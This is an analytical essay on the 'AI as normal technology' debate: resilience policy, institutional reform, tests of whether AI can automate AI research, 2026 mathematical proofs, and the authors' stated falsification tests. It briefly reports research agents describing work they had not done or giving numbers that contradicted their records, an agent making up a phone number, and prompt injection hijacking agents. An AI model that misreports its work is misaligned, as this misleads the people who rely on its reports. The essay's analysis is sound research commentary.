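Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect institutions to prevent every harm, so their main policy is to build resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends protecting democratic foundations such as a free press, hiring more technical experts into government, and setting up early warning systems, with legal protection for whistleblowers. They think these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. They also favour open models, more competition and a variety of regulators. Because these last three could make a superintelligence harder to control, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

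Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that if everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They want laws now on transparency and on reporting harmful incidents, so a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, goes too far in taking them to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature.

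In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government controls. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they conceded that attackers can do harm without going through the slow process of adopting AI in an organisation. Slow diffusion therefore offers little protection against deliberate misuse, and the risk depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

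Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about institutions' ability to adapt because of the history of cybersecurity. For years, automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders used them too and knew their own systems better, so software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan admit earlier changes in cybersecurity were painful, and teenagers once brought down major shopping sites and search engines. They also say many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

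In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner agrees that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading is a mistake, but complains that many opponents of nonproliferation offer no alternative. Toner suggests that governments and companies prepare during "adaptation buffers", the periods before new capabilities become widely available. A capability may at first require a world-class computing cluster, and it often takes a couple of years before it can run on a powerful home computer.

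Kapoor and Narayanan think there is less time to prepare. They estimate that the most advanced AI is at most a few months ahead of what is publicly available, partly because laboratories sell access to their best models. A hospital can hardly replace its old computer systems in a few months, so most of the work would have to be done before a dangerous capability appears. Yet they describe government policy on resilience so far as "underwhelming". In May, they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which both sides of the debate support. Their policy is weakest here because it relies on governments doing well at something they have mostly neglected.

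Others have also taken up the idea of resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. The OpenAI Foundation announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. That is a large sum for researchers but only about an eighth of one percent of the annualised revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic had together reached by July 2026.

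### From predicting barriers to reforming them

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly used barriers to explain why AI's effects would be gradual. They already wanted to lower some of these barriers, and Narayanan summed up their policy in his World Bank slides as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". But they had few detailed proposals, and in September 2025 they wrote that they were only beginning to identify specific reforms.

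The paper on legal services discusses many possible reforms. Courts could appoint neutral experts instead of letting each side hire its own, governments could pay for more judges, and people could choose AI arbitration if they wanted a quick decision. Arizona and Utah have already loosened their rules on who can own law firms, and Utah can also exempt companies from the ban on non-lawyers giving legal advice. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of approved providers in Arizona grew from 19 to 136. In Utah, it fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the requirements, although the regulator had received only 20 complaints in total.

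Curl and colleagues see this as scant evidence of harm. It is also weak evidence of safety because, as they say, clients find it hard to judge legal advice even in hindsight. People who do not know they got bad advice do not complain. The two states' decisions do show that political choices can speed diffusion or reverse it within three years.

By November 2026, institutional reform had become central to the plans for the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founders based it on four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that institutions provide stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs many defences against AI's risks, of which alignment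 is only one, and that resilience must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues also placed their view on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. People in the top left think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI executives there, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who see slowing AI development as the main way to keep people safe. People in the bottom right treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL is in the top right, with people who take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously.

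Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where optimists say superintelligence will soon cure most diseases and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptics about trials, but then ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing more of the testing on computers.

The chart is a useful summary of STABL's position but is less fair to its opponents. Kokotajlo, for example, expects bottlenecks to delay even a superintelligence by about a year, so he accepts that they exist but disagrees about how strong they are. People who want to slow AI development may also take institutions very seriously, since slowing the technology is one way to give courts and hospitals ten years to adapt if they need it.

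The reform programme also has to deal with barriers that both delay benefits and protect people. A long clinical trial delays a good drug, but it also gives harmful side effects time to appear. If reformers remove the delay without finding another way to detect the harm, they also remove some of the time to adapt that made slow diffusion reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues need evidence about which barriers protect people and which only cause delay, and the dispute over Utah's 20 complaints shows how hard such evidence can be to get.

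### The right to refuse

Most critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think they underestimate AI. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026), who writes about education and technology, instead objects to the word "normal". Watters accepts that they chose it to counter exaggerated claims about superintelligence, but argues that it also presents AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that supposedly lead to progress. Watters thinks this discourages people from asking who benefits from AI and whether to use it at all. The argument draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that engineers in post-war America served the interests of company owners and government agencies while presenting their work as neutral.

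Watters also suggests that the change between *AI Snake Oil* and "AI as Normal Technology" may reflect people getting used to false claims about AI rather than a change in the technology. In an earlier post, Watters called the common claim that generative AI is here to stay speculation. Narayanan and Kapoor make almost the same claim when they write that "AI is not going away".

Shah (2026), in *Refusing Educational Technology*, argues that education tends to be optimistic about technology by default, and that the rational response to unproven tools such as generative AI is to be cautious and ready to refuse them. A school that adopts a harmful tool can affect thousands of children before anyone has evaluated it.

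Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rejects technological determinism, so calling AI a normal technology does not imply that people must accept it. Societies have refused normal technologies before. The essay mentions nuclear power, which accidents made so unpopular in many countries that it never reached its potential. Narayanan and Kapoor treat decisions not to use AI for some task as an ordinary part of diffusion, and they allow that the reasons may be rational. *AI is Manna for Writing Studies*, an article by a writing scholar, uses their phrase in a similar way. It treats AI as a normal technology to ask the questions that the field has long asked about writing tools, and explicitly not to normalise AI.

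This answers Watters's objection to the word better than it answers the worry behind it. When Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, they gave two examples of people obstructing progress: resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They may be right about both, but a teacher who wants to keep chatbots out of a classroom would probably have no comparable statistics to settle the matter, and might object even if the chatbot raised test scores. The announcement does not address how institutions should treat a refusal based on values rather than evidence of harm.

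## Whether AI can automate AI research

The AI 2027 scenario depends on AI taking over AI research. Without that step, the scenario has no sudden climb to superintelligence, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors would disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor only about how fast models improve and how fast firms adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor first said that their thesis did not depend on whether AI can automate AI research, because nobody can remove limits outside AI systems by designing a better system. That reasoning is sound for drug trials and the law but much weaker inside an AI company. In September 2025 they named no outside limit that would hold such a company back.

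In August 2026, AI as Normal Technology summarised experiments with research agents and named several possible obstacles to automating AI research. Companies may run short of computing power, or may have to collect data from experiments in the real world. There may also be obstacles that nobody has noticed because others come first. For example, few people realised that AI companies would need to build power supplies until the companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Such obstacles are plausible, but nobody can test for them in advance.

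### Four kinds of progress

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay that contrasted the pursuit of AGI with the Manhattan Project. When the bomb exploded, everyone could see that the project had reached its goal, and the effects were immediate. They argued that people disagree about which systems would count as AGI, and that no level of capability would transform the economy at once, because companies would still have to build products and reorganise their work.

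Narayanan developed this idea in his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology. He distinguished four things that people often treat as one:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successor
- humanlike AI, which matches people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity
- economically transformative AI, which can do a wide range of valuable work
- superintelligence, which would far exceed people.

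Narayanan said that none of the four implies any of the others, and that it is "a little bit silly" to expect the rest to follow almost automatically from self-improvement. He compared AI researchers to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands from far away but need separate names as they get closer.

He expects self-improvement in the near future to help most with things computers can measure, such as a model's speed and efficiency. Creativity is much harder to measure, so he thinks humanlike AI is a long way off. But he thinks existing models are already capable enough to transform the economy. Even if they never improved, people would gradually remove the barriers to using them over a couple of decades.

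The claim that none of these things implies another is easy to accept because it is weak. It leaves open whether one would cause another. Whether self-improvement would cause humanlike AI depends on the kind of self-improvement. At the modest end of the range that Narayanan described, automated trial and error might make models cheaper without making them more creative. At the other end, AI would replace the creativity of the world's AI researchers. Such AI would already have the ability that he presents as a barrier to humanlike AI, so this kind of self-improvement would bring much of what humanlike AI requires.

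Humanlike AI would in turn make economic change easier, because AI that learned on the job as well as people do would weaken several of the barriers to adoption. Wider adoption can also speed up self-improvement, because customers who use AI at work pay for the computing power that companies need for research.

The distinction between the laboratory and the wider economy is better supported, because even a company trying to automate its own research accepts it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production, markets or how societies organise themselves. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election come sooner. Anthropic expects that such bottlenecks would still set the pace of change for most people, even if its laboratory ran as fast as its computers allowed.

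### The shadow evaluations

Researchers usually use one of two methods to test whether AI can do AI research. They either set tasks that a computer can score, which leaves out most open-ended work, or submit AI-written papers to conferences, whose reviewers are overworked and inconsistent. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

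Kirgis and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, tried a third method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's work as if it were a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

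The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about the need for an alarm that would warn users when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies. It had six days, $3,000 in model credits, separate credits to rent specialised chips, its own virtual computer and full web access. It could request reviews from an AI subagent that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The team originally set a five-day deadline, but added a day when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had marked "Weak Reject".

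The human authors scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 overall ("Reject") and the data paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). They found the writing hard to follow and the choice of data poorly justified. The second agent had tried a few signals that might have triggered an alarm and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

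Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure.

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. They tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and then drew broad conclusions.
- They did not solve problems creatively. When a review found a basic flaw, they added caveats or chose a less ambitious claim. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".
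- They did not backtrack far enough. The second agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never found a new one, although it had 110 hours left.
- They used their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model credits, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers were longer than NeurIPS allows, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

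The agents did far better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented computers and produced complete papers, with very little human help. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, but neither agent did. The group's median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance had been 30 percent. The graders also thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and similar to their own early ones.

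The team then repeated the data experiment with another model and scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. This agent did better in that it used real data of the right kind. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, much of it trying out ideas, leaving little for large experiments or writing the paper. It made no new contribution either.

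Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their study. The sample was only two papers. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. A fault in OpenClaw reset one agent 14 times and the other five times, and each time the agent lost some of what it had been working on. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They published the reviews of both papers, and the logs for the one that has since become public, so that others can check their work.

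Their known position probably matters less for the grades than for the explanation. Only a very biased grader would give a good paper a 1 out of 6, and the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted a draft either. But the team's co-authors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early conclusion. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, for instance by restarting the agent with an empty memory. The instructions may also have contributed, since they required a paper and did not let an agent report failure. The standard was also high, as most NeurIPS submissions are turned down. Nguyen confirmed from his own work that the signals the agent had rejected do not work.

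### Tests with newer models

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote of "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They planned to repeat the shadow evaluations regularly with better models but had not yet reported a new round. Other researchers have since run similar tests with newer models.

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The 15 projects, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, could all be done on a computer. Nine agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted every project with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions.

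In this test, 114 papers failed an honesty check, usually because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers, so it may depend heavily on the task and the instructions. Misreporting also seems to be less common in some newer models. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six. However, GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and may have graded its own papers too leniently. A paper had to meet all its conditions to succeed, and Lee and colleagues do not say how often human scientists would have met them all.

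*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that is closer to what AI companies do. Agents had to invent a training method as good as one recently published by people, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but their best method achieved only 15 percent of the human method's improvement.

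*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents the broadest test, which came out in December. About 60 AI researchers wrote its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to designing models. An agent starts each task from a working baseline, and its score is the percentage of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result that it closes. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with an average of 29.7 percent. On pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2 percent. These scores look worse than they are, because a perfect result may be impossible and a human expert might also close only a third of the gap.

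These results complicate the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks. A computer can score every task in RSI Bench and measure the gain from a new training method, yet agents did poorly on both. It may matter more how quickly and cheaply an agent can find out whether an idea works. A program that checks proofs or runs software tests can often answer in seconds, whereas a training experiment can take days and give an ambiguous result. If so, some parts of AI research may be hard to automate even though companies can measure success.

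There is also some evidence of progress on open-ended tasks. Tang (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, had a fairly small model organise copies of itself into teams, judge their work, and then train on records of what they had done. After two rounds, its performance per unit of text it produced was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four open-ended benchmarks. This is a self-improvement loop that works without an automatic answer key. But a model can score better on that measure partly by writing less, and two rounds are too few to show whether the gains would continue. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the field and found systems that had become better at improving themselves in limited settings, but no reliable acceleration.

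### What the AI companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is the fullest public account of automated research inside a company. It reports that Claude already carries out experiments as well as skilled people or better, but that large gaps remain in choosing what to work on. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar. The two groups differ mainly on how much those gaps matter.

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading this as a gain in the speed of real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with.

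In another experiment, Anthropic had AI agents work on a safety problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, but Kirgis and colleagues list it among the verifiable tasks because a computer could score every attempt. Both descriptions are partly right, since the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

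Anthropic also tried to measure Claude's judgement. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had chosen moments when its researchers had gone wrong, these percentages do not show that Claude had better judgement than they did, and the improvement between models is more informative than either figure. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

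Anthropic has an interest in this story. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was preparing to go public when it published the account. A month earlier, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the account, had put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI has made similar claims with less detail. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but did not mention this in its 81-page report on the new model.

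*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents can have useful research ideas. Agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had already defined each failure and found a way to measure it, which is often the hardest part of alignment research.

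An agent that works on its own also has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

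TASTE bears on how long the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks will last. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if an AI system could judge research reliably, companies could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers, much as they use automatic tests to train better AI programmers. Open-ended research would then become a kind of verifiable task. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations looked promising because they found many of the flaws that the human graders later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. TASTE's results suggest that AI judges are not yet good enough to be used for this training, and that general gains in capability do not necessarily make models better judges.

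### Acceleration without full automation

The METR report that prompted the AI 2027 forecasters' November revision gives an outside view of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) says a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

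The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. It falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Benchmarks may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or the company may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the missing information could help other developers move faster.

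Anthropic was also less certain in private. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that, in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

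METR's findings and the shadow evaluations suggest that a company can speed up its research considerably with agents that cannot do a whole project well. Kirgis and colleagues anticipated this, writing that the skills they tested might not be necessary for faster AI progress and that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick progress wherever success is easy to verify. METR's evidence comes mostly from such tasks, so it does not show that they are wrong about tasks where success is harder to verify.

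Anthropic replies that the rest may be small. It says that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments and that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, by its account, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Narayanan gives far more weight to moments of insight. AI's history partly supports both views, since the transformer was a rare idea that made years of routine improvement possible. Agents that could do only the routine work would speed up progress for a while, but the gains might shrink until someone had the next big idea.

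### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics best shows what AI can achieve when a computer can check the result. In May 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said he would recommend it without hesitation for *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, called further results that summer "big news", but he rejected talk of replacing mathematicians because the system had drawn on more than a century of accumulated theory.

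In his keynote, Narayanan allowed that there might be a few examples of AI creativity "in narrow domains like Erdos problems". But he said language models seemed nowhere close to the famous moments of insight in which a scientist connects fields that had seemed unrelated. He offered several possible reasons, stressing that they were only hypotheses. People may build their ideas from a few simple and flexible concepts, partly because their memory is so limited. They can also improve their understanding of a problem while working on it, and come back the next day better able to solve it.

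Much bigger results came within four months.

- The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture concerns the limits of quantum computers. In early November, a research system belonging to the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it on the third day of a run, using an unreleased Anthropic model. As Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), the proof has a certificate from the proof checker Lean, and human experts have gone through it and understood it.
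- The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Decades of research had lowered the best known value from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) how OpenAI published a faster method in October and an AI-generated proof in November that no method can do better.
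- The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Its proof, made with AI, also came in November.

These results fit the claim that AI advances fastest where success is easy to verify, but they fit Narayanan's view of creativity much less well. He called creativity the epitome of an unverifiable task because nobody knows how to test for it. But a company can reward a model for finding correct proofs without having a test for creativity. If a proof requires a creative idea, a model that learns to find such proofs must produce creative ideas, whatever happens inside it. Mathematicians had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so the ability to help find one is hard to call narrow.

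The result on matrix multiplication also involved some open-ended work, because the exponent had to be discovered before anyone could prove it. Many researchers expected it to be 2, and it turned out to be 9/4. The other two problems were well-known statements to prove or disprove. Still, people had long agreed that the exponent was worth finding. None of the three results shows that AI can decide which new questions mathematicians should ask, and AI researchers spend much of their time on such decisions.

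The proofs also overtook a prediction that both sides of the debate shared. In the joint statement of November 2025, the six writers expected that AI would not independently discover new science by early 2029. Whether they were wrong depends on what "independently" and "science" mean. In the ordinary sense of the words, the prediction failed within a year, because a system that produces a proof after three days of work, where experts had failed, has independently discovered something new. One could still defend the prediction on a narrower reading, since people chose the problems, mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI has yet to pick its own question in biology or physics, test it and find something important.

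This failure does not support either side, but it shows that Narayanan and Kapoor can misjudge how soon AI will acquire a particular ability, even though their thesis allows for rapid gains in capability. Their claim that AI research will remain difficult to automate is also a judgement about ability, which is a reason to be cautious about it.

### How much of the research AI would have to do

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that AI can do would speed up research only slightly overall. Whether this is true depends on what share of research those parts make up. The formula used earlier for software engineers gives the following results.

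| Share of research that becomes 100 times as fast | Overall speed-up | Time needed for ten years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90 percent | 9 times | 13 months |
| 99 percent | 50 times | 10 weeks |

The description of AI as normal technology is right if half of the work is automated, but not if 90 percent is, because an AI company that made ten years of progress in 13 months would be very far from normal. AI 2027's estimate of a 25-fold speed-up would require AI to do about 97 percent of the work a hundred times as fast. The 1.7-fold speed-up that the forecasters attribute to AI at Anthropic in late 2026 requires AI to do only about 42 percent of the work at that speed.

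Anthropic says that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of research. If people did that 1 to 9 percent and AI did the rest 100 times as fast, research would go 10 to 50 times as fast. AI would not need good judgement, because people would supply it. But if judging results, spotting dead ends and starting again take up half of a good researcher's time, the same AI would only double the pace. The shadow evaluations suggest that these activities occur throughout a project. The agents started with good ideas but went wrong in the many decisions that followed.

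The percentages also have to include time spent waiting for computers, which faster coding does not shorten. AI can help by making experiments more efficient or by choosing better ones, and Anthropic's test of training code shows that models have become very good at improving efficiency. But companies have a limited number of chips, and agents testing many ideas at once would have to share them. A company could buy more, but manufacturers would need time to make them and utilities would need time to supply the power. These limits are outside the AI system, like those Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind from the beginning, and they apply inside the laboratory too.

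## What the authors said would count against them

Narayanan and Kapoor said in advance several times, mostly in April 2025, what results would count against their view. That month, Cotra and Narayanan spent much of their published conversation looking for observations that would distinguish their views. Each proposed about half of the tests.

Narayanan preferred comparing whole worldviews to asking the narrow yes-or-no questions that forecasters usually ask. He would collect many indicators and use human judgement to decide which worldview fits them better. He admitted that his claim about a speed limit was too imprecise for a forecasting site such as Metaculus, "but that doesn't mean it isn't testable". His method suits a broad claim, though two people can disagree about which worldview the same indicators support.

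| Date and place | What would count | The authors' words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, to Cotra | Skills from games carry over to open-ended tasks, or simulations become truly convincing | "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" | Unmeasured |
| April 2025, to Cotra | An agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if slow and costly | "That would be super convincing" | Not met in published tests |
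| April 2025, to Cotra | A real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a laboratory | "The most convincing set of experiments" | Partly met, in programming |
| April 2025, to Cotra | Fluency in a new language from a phrasebook | "pretty strong evidence" | Unmeasured |
| April 2025, to Cotra | Better reasoning makes up for a poor grasp of context | "that would shift my views" | Unmeasured |
| April 2025, to Cotra | A general personal assistant that works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | "It would significantly change my evaluation" | Partly met |
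| April 2025, to Cotra | AI companies defer to AI in very broad areas | "would substantially change my views" | Partly met |
| April 2025, to Cotra | Cyberattack gains on defence as AI improves | "maybe we should consider where to apply the brakes" | Unmeasured |
| April 2025, essay | Rapid adoption in tasks with serious consequences | "a key metric to track" | Partly met, in war, which the essay left out |
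| April 2025, essay | AI clearly beats trained people at forecasting geopolitical events | "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" | Not met, but close |
| April 2025, essay | AI clearly beats trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest | "We make the same prediction" | Unmeasured |
| September 2025, guide | Recursive self-improvement | "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved" | Not met |
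| November 2025, joint statement | Companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade | "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful" | Not met |

AI had clearly passed none of these tests by December 2026, but several of the verdicts are open to argument.

### Assistants, shopping agents and skills from the laboratory

The test with the nearest deadline concerns a personal assistant. Cotra described a fairly general one that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for Narayanan to want it. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, everyone expected such agents within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, high costs, confusion about context, and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email hijack an agent. If developers overcame all these barriers in one or two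 years, "even for one application", he would want to understand how it happened so quickly.

Agents in late 2026 are general enough, but probably not dependable enough for most people to let them book flights unsupervised. The agent that published an iPhone app for Kapoor and his colleagues handled certificates, forms and Apple's reviewers, but it also made up a phone number.

Yet the words "even for one application" make the test easier to pass than it first seems. Programmers took up coding agents within a year or two, and many no longer want to work without them. Narayanan could answer that people still check the code, so programmers have worked around the reliability problem without solving it. In his July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, he said that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and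 being fully automated. By that rule, a general assistant could already run low-stakes errands alone, so whether Cotra's assistant was possible depends on whether booking the wrong flight counts as high stakes.

The shopping agent is a cleaner test because it sets cost aside. Cotra imagined an agent that a small team had made reliable by having it triple-check everything, which left it too slow and expensive to sell. In April 2025, Narayanan had seen nothing to suggest that extra computing power alone could solve the reliability problem. His team later found that reliability had risen far less than accuracy, but this supports his view only indirectly. The team compared different models in a fixed set-up and did not test whether spending more time and money would make an agent reliable. Someone with a large budget could run that test with existing models.

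The tests of learning are hard to score because companies rarely disclose everything they train their models on. Suppose a model talks to a client and then drafts an excellent legal complaint. If its developer had trained it on thousands of such conversations, the complaint would not be evidence that skills carry over from one kind of task to another. Cotra had the same difficulty with the phrasebook test, because it is hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know a language. She also found the existing study unsatisfying because it had not aimed at real fluency.

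Programming is the best candidate for a real-world skill that AI models gained mostly in the laboratory. A computer can check much of the work, so companies can train a model without waiting for customers to find its mistakes. But outsiders don't know how much the companies also learned from customers. Narayanan's examples were driving, planning a wedding and drafting a legal complaint, which no automatic test can check in the same way.

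Narayanan also has a simple test of whether a model understands its situation. He plays rock-paper-scissors with each new model by text and lets it go first, so he always wins. When he asks why he is so good at the game, the model may say he can read robot minds, because it doesn't recognize that the players are supposed to move at the same time. One version of GPT-4 behaved very differently from another, which he attributed to extra training in context. He doubted that better reasoning alone could fix such confusion. If it could, developers would have less need to train a model separately for every setting.

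### Deference inside AI companies

Cotra's most important test was about how AI companies use their own systems. She asked Narayanan to imagine that their internal records showed them letting AI lead a team, handle purchasing decisions and move significant sums of money. He said this would be really strong evidence against his view.

Part of it has happened, since AI writes most of Anthropic's code and Claude reviews it. These are large responsibilities, but they are limited to programming, and there is no comparable evidence about purchasing or budgets. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 came closest to the view Cotra had wanted.

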